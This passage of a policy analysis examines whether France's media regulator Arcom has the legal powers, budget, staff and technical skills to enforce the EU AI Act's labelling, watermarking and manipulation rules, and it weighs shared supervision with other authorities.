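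The platform has not breached the AI Act by hosting the clip. If Arcom suspects a risk to the election, it can report this to the Commission, which decides whether to open proceedings under the DSA. If the firm paid the platform to show the video, the rules on political advertising would also apply, and the CNIL would be interested in how the firm chose its audience.

Ordinary users who shared the clip have no labelling duty, but Arcom has begun to take an interest in those with large audiences. *Arcom / Présidentielle* (Svoboda, 2026) quotes Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, who calls content creators and their treatment of news "a new and massive phenomenon". Arcom wants them to respect pluralism before the presidential election, but pluralism concerns the balance of political views, so a creator could respect it while sharing unlabelled deepfakes.

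### For and against shared supervision

The campaign video partly supports the case for the plan, whose supporters stress sector knowledge and familiar regulators. Arcom knows how a newsroom should check a clip, and the DGCCRF would be better at tracing a fraudulent advertiser. Sharing the work also means that Arcom could go ahead alone if the DGCCRF hesitated to investigate a video made for its minister's party.

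*EU AI Act Implementation* argues that the plan would require a clear division of responsibilities and closer coordination to keep authorities from duplicating work. The authorities could also reach the conflicting interpretations that Goodwin warned of. If an advertisement imitates a documentary, Arcom might accept it as a creative work that needs only a discreet notice, while the DGCCRF, with consumers in mind, might insist on a full label, leaving the company unsure which to follow.

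Shared work can also leave gaps, because each authority may assume the other is dealing with a case. AI companions are a likely example. The omnibus has already created another gap by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The chart predates this ban and doesn't assign it to any authority.

The case for sharing is strongest for deepfakes and manipulation, where the two authorities would bring different knowledge to the same facts. It is weakest for marking, because experience with television or consumer fraud does little to answer technical questions such as whether a watermark survives compression. Giving one authority the lead on marking would lose little expertise, and the smaller providers, which are the ones left for France to supervise, would not have to deal with two.

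## Whether Arcom has the powers, staff and skills

Arcom has no powers under the AI Act yet, because France has not passed the law that would designate it.

### The missing law

When the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 passed, the government was still drafting a DDADUE bill, one of the omnibus bills that adapt French law to several EU laws at once. Of the draft's articles on the AI Act, the one Arcep reviewed, Article 23-4, covered only radio equipment and gave Arcom no role, but it shows what a designation involves. It amended the telecoms code to name the responsible agency and to let officers look for and record breaches of the AI Act. Arcom would likewise need to be named in a statute and have staff with a legal right to investigate.

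Ministers cannot give Arcom the job by decree. Under a French statute of January 2017, only legislation can define what an independent authority does.

The government took the designation provisions out of the bill before sending it to Parliament in November 2025. *EU AI Act Implementation* cites a report by the news service Contexte that links the delay to deadlines for transposing EU directives. Directives generally need a national law to take effect, but the AI Act does not, so the designation provisions presumably looked easier to postpone. The government may have hoped to speed up the bill, but actuEL DJ reported on 3 December 2026 that it was still not law, although the Senate had adopted it at first reading under an accelerated procedure.

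The economy minister presented a new DDADUE bill to the Council of Ministers on 25 November 2026, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). Its 52 articles range from foreign investment screening to environmental criminal law and include provisions on the AI Act. Parliament has not passed the bill. The designation plan does not bind Parliament, which could change or remove Arcom's share of the work.

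Parliament has little time to pass the new bill, because it normally stops sitting for some weeks before a presidential election and the next one is in spring 2027. If the bill takes as long as the last one, Arcom will have no AI Act powers before the end of 2027.

### What designation would add

Most of the powers come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act extends to AI systems and to both their providers and deployers. An authority can demand documents and technical data, inspect premises without notice, and obtain products under a cover identity to test them. Arcom could open an ordinary customer account with a voice-cloning service and check whether the recordings are marked as AI-generated. It could order the company to correct a breach and, if the company refused, restrict the system or take it off the market. For high-risk systems, it could also examine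 the training data and, as a last resort, the source code.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion would risk up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Many of the providers left to Arcom would fall under this lower limit, because the AI Office supervises the largest ones. The limits are higher for the banned forms of manipulation, at €35 million or 7%.

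When an authority sets a fine, it must consider, among other things, whether another authority has already fined the company for the same breach. This matters for Arcom because it would share six of its seven areas with other authorities.

The AI Act leaves much to the French legislature, including the penalty rules and whether courts impose the fines. The provisions on newspapers may be the hardest to write. Arcom might want to see drafts, notes and messages to check whether an editor reviewed an AI-written article, but French press law protects journalists' sources. Powers designed for inspecting factories and warehouses could do real damage in a newsroom, so the new law would need to limit their use there.

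### What Arcom can do in the meantime

An advertising agency that publishes an unlabelled deepfake today is breaking the AI Act, but Arcom cannot open a case against it, demand its files, order it to add a label or fine it. Under the Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but France has not yet designated one to receive such complaints. Arcom also lacks the status that would give it free access to providers' detectors under the code of practice.

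Arcom can still use broadcasting law against a channel and the DSA against a platform. Neither law helps much with an image generator, a retailer's chatbot, an advertising agency or a newspaper. Arcom can also prepare by training staff, meeting companies and trying out publicly available detection tools, none of which requires designation.

Companies that ignore Article 50 still face some legal risk. The AI Office can act against the providers it supervises without waiting for France, and a competitor or a victim could try to rely on the Act in a civil court. A provider whose generator still leaves its images unmarked when the French law takes effect will also be in breach on that day. Arcom probably could not fine anyone for a single deepfake published earlier, because French law does not allow retroactive penalties.

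### Money and staff

Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, equipment and staff. Enough staff must be permanently available, and their expertise must include AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must review these needs every year.

Arcom had a budget of €49.9 million in 2025 and could employ up to the equivalent of 379 full-time staff. The government requested €50.5 million for 2026, an increase of 1.25%, according to *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement* (Masset, 2025), an opinion written for the Senate's law committee on the draft budget. The draft created no posts for the independent authorities in Arcom's part of the budget. Masset expected Arcom to supervise deepfakes and some AI systems, and warned that limited resources at Arcom and the CNIL could hamper the regulation of AI.

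The increase is about €620,000. On Szczurek's figures, Arcom budgeted roughly €95,000 per member of staff in 2025, so the extra money would pay for six or seven people if no other costs rose.

Masset gives no estimate of how many people Arcom would need for the AI Act. The CNIL put its own needs at 15 extra posts for 2026 and told Masset that it had received no additional resources. Masset proposed giving it ten. The CNIL's estimate works out to one post for each of its 15 areas in the designation plan, and the same ratio would give Arcom seven. The comparison is crude because the CNIL would be alone in most of its areas and Arcom in only one. Still, it suggests that the need is modest, since seven posts would add less than 2% to Arcom's permitted staff.

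Martin Ajdari, Arcom's president, has said its budget and resources are "not sufficient" for what Parliament and the public expect. Advanced Television's *France* reports that Arcom expects to recruit 30 more people over two years. Some might work on AI systems, but Ajdari stressed the teams that deal with online platforms. The article also lists other urgent work, including the ban on social networks for children under 15 that President Macron wanted.

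Arcom may struggle to fill all the posts it is allowed. In 2025 it employed the equivalent of 362.7 full-time staff, about 16 below its limit. Staff representatives told Szczurek that Arcom had trouble attracting and keeping people as its remit grew, particularly in digital regulation. More than 90% of its staff are on contracts rather than career civil servants. This should make it easier to hire engineers from industry, though they can also return to industry jobs.

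Arcom's funding is vulnerable to political decisions because a state grant provides 99% of its income. In October 2025 a member of the National Assembly proposed halving the 2026 grant, a cut of €25.3 million (Boulogne, 2025, *Amendement n°II-CF1136*), but the amendment failed. The sponsors of another amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, wanted more staff and resources for Arcom. They had opposed the 2024 law that widened its powers over the internet, but argued that those powers would be more proportionate if Arcom had the means to do its work properly.

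Masset writes that the independence of such authorities depends on the resources Parliament grants them. If Arcom investigated a party's deepfakes, that party's members of Parliament would later vote on Arcom's budget.

### Competing tasks

Arcom's strategic plan for 2026–2028 continues its shift from broadcasting towards platforms and "systemic risks", as Szczepanski (2026) describes in *"Disinformation," "hate," "systemic risks"*. "Systemic risks" is the DSA's term for the harm that very large platforms can do to society. Szczepanski adds that the political agreement behind this shift is starting to weaken.

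Arcom's DSA work is growing. Masset mentions new responsibilities for Arcom and the CNIL on algorithmic transparency, ad targeting and the profiling of minors. The EU's media freedom regulation, most of which has applied since August 2025, involves media regulators in assessing how mergers affect pluralism. Under the new law on press publishers, Arcom may have to work out what a platform owes for using news articles, which requires economists more than AI engineers.

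Political advertising is in much the same position as AI. The EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025, but the article that would designate Arcom and the CNIL is in the 2025 DDADUE bill, which Parliament has still not passed. The Senate's culture committee adopted its version of that article on 3 February 2026.

Arcom's older work has not become lighter either. In February 2024 the Conseil d'État ruled that Arcom must consider all of a channel's programmes and everyone who takes part in them when judging its pluralism. Szczurek found the new method complex and saw a risk that it would lead to more complaints.

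Complaints had already risen from 31,870 in 2023 to 112,854 in 2024. The equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff handled the 2024 complaints, or more than 13,000 each. Even so, Arcom cut the handling time from 110 to 90 days by adding two people, improving its software and simplifying internal approval. This is a good sign that it can absorb new work. But 90 days is far too long for a deepfake released in the last week of an election campaign, and a complaint about an AI system may require technical tests as well as a review of the clip.

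Szczurek warned that Arcom could spread its resources too thinly unless Parliament set clear priorities. Szczurek's report recommends prioritising online piracy, which cost the legal audiovisual market an estimated €1.5 billion in 2023. Without money reserved for AI supervision, Arcom would have to take staff from work that other members of Parliament consider more urgent.

### Technical help from outside

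Under the designation plan, Arcom could turn to PEReN and ANSSI for expertise. PEReN specialises in the regulation of digital platforms, so it is better suited to help test chatbots and image generators. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers defeat technical protections, which would help Arcom judge whether someone could remove or forge a watermark.

Szczurek recommended that Arcom pool more expertise with other authorities. But seventeen authorities would share the same experts, and someone would have to decide whose requests came first. ANSSI also has new work under EU cybersecurity laws, but it is better funded for this work, since Masset reports that the draft 2026 budget gave its parent body, the defence and security secretariat, 18 new posts and €25 million more.

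ANSSI and PEReN are both part of the government, which would not matter in most cases. But if Arcom had to examine a video made for the governing party, its technical evidence might come from people who work for ministers. The party's opponents could then doubt the result, even if the experts were honest.

The research institute Inria could provide a second opinion. Ajdari and Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, have signed a framework agreement to develop scientific and technological expertise for regulating platforms and changes in broadcasting, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : convention cadre avec l'Inria* (14 October 2026). Inria's researchers could help design tests and assess new watermarking methods. They are less suited to routine inspections, which have to meet legal deadlines and produce evidence that a company's lawyers cannot easily discredit.

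Outside help alone would not satisfy Article 70, which requires staff who are permanently available. Arcom would need at least a few people who could specify a test, judge the result and defend it in court.

### How far Arcom's experience would help

Supporters of Arcom's role can point to its directorate for online platforms, its work on disinformation and its experience of deciding whether the public has been misled. As the DSA coordinator, it is also used to asking technology companies how their services work.

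The main argument against Arcom's suitability is that checking an AI system requires different skills from its existing work. The largest group of its staff, the equivalent of 104 full-time employees in 2024, authorises broadcasters and negotiates agreements with them. Under the DSA, the Commission leads on the very large platforms, so Arcom has less direct experience of investigating them than one might expect from its title of coordinator.

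Disinformation work also overlaps only partly with Article 50. Masset reports that Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign digital interference, has observed that foreign operations now aim less to spread misleading content than to exploit existing tensions and polarise opinion. A genuine video of a riot with an inflammatory caption written by a person can do that well, and it needs no AI label.

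The case for Arcom is strongest on labelling. Deciding whether a fake interview is evident satire, or whether a documentary's notice is clear enough, is similar to Arcom's work on television programmes. Its knowledge of newsrooms would help it judge whether an editor has properly checked an AI-written article, although it would have to learn how newspapers work. Checking whether a chatbot is identified as an AI usually requires little technical skill.

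Marking is much harder. Suppose Arcom tests 100 cropped images and the provider's detector misses five. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. To measure it to within one percentage point, Arcom would need nearly 2,000 images. It would also have to show that its crops were typical of what users do. Neither the Act nor the code of practice sets a limit on misses, so Arcom would have to show that 5% was too high as well, and a company facing a fine would contest every step.

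To enforce the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, Arcom may need psychologists and controlled experiments to prove that an AI system distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, harm. It rarely needs either to handle a complaint about a programme.

AI systems used to influence elections would require the most detailed technical work. Arcom and the CNIL would have to examine how a provider chose its data, tested the system and controlled its risks. These requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027, so Arcom has a year to hire or train people. It has no such period for marking, but there it would mostly deal with smaller providers, many of which use other companies' models and watermarks. A few engineers with access to PEReN and Inria could probably handle that work if Arcom did not reassign them to newer tasks.
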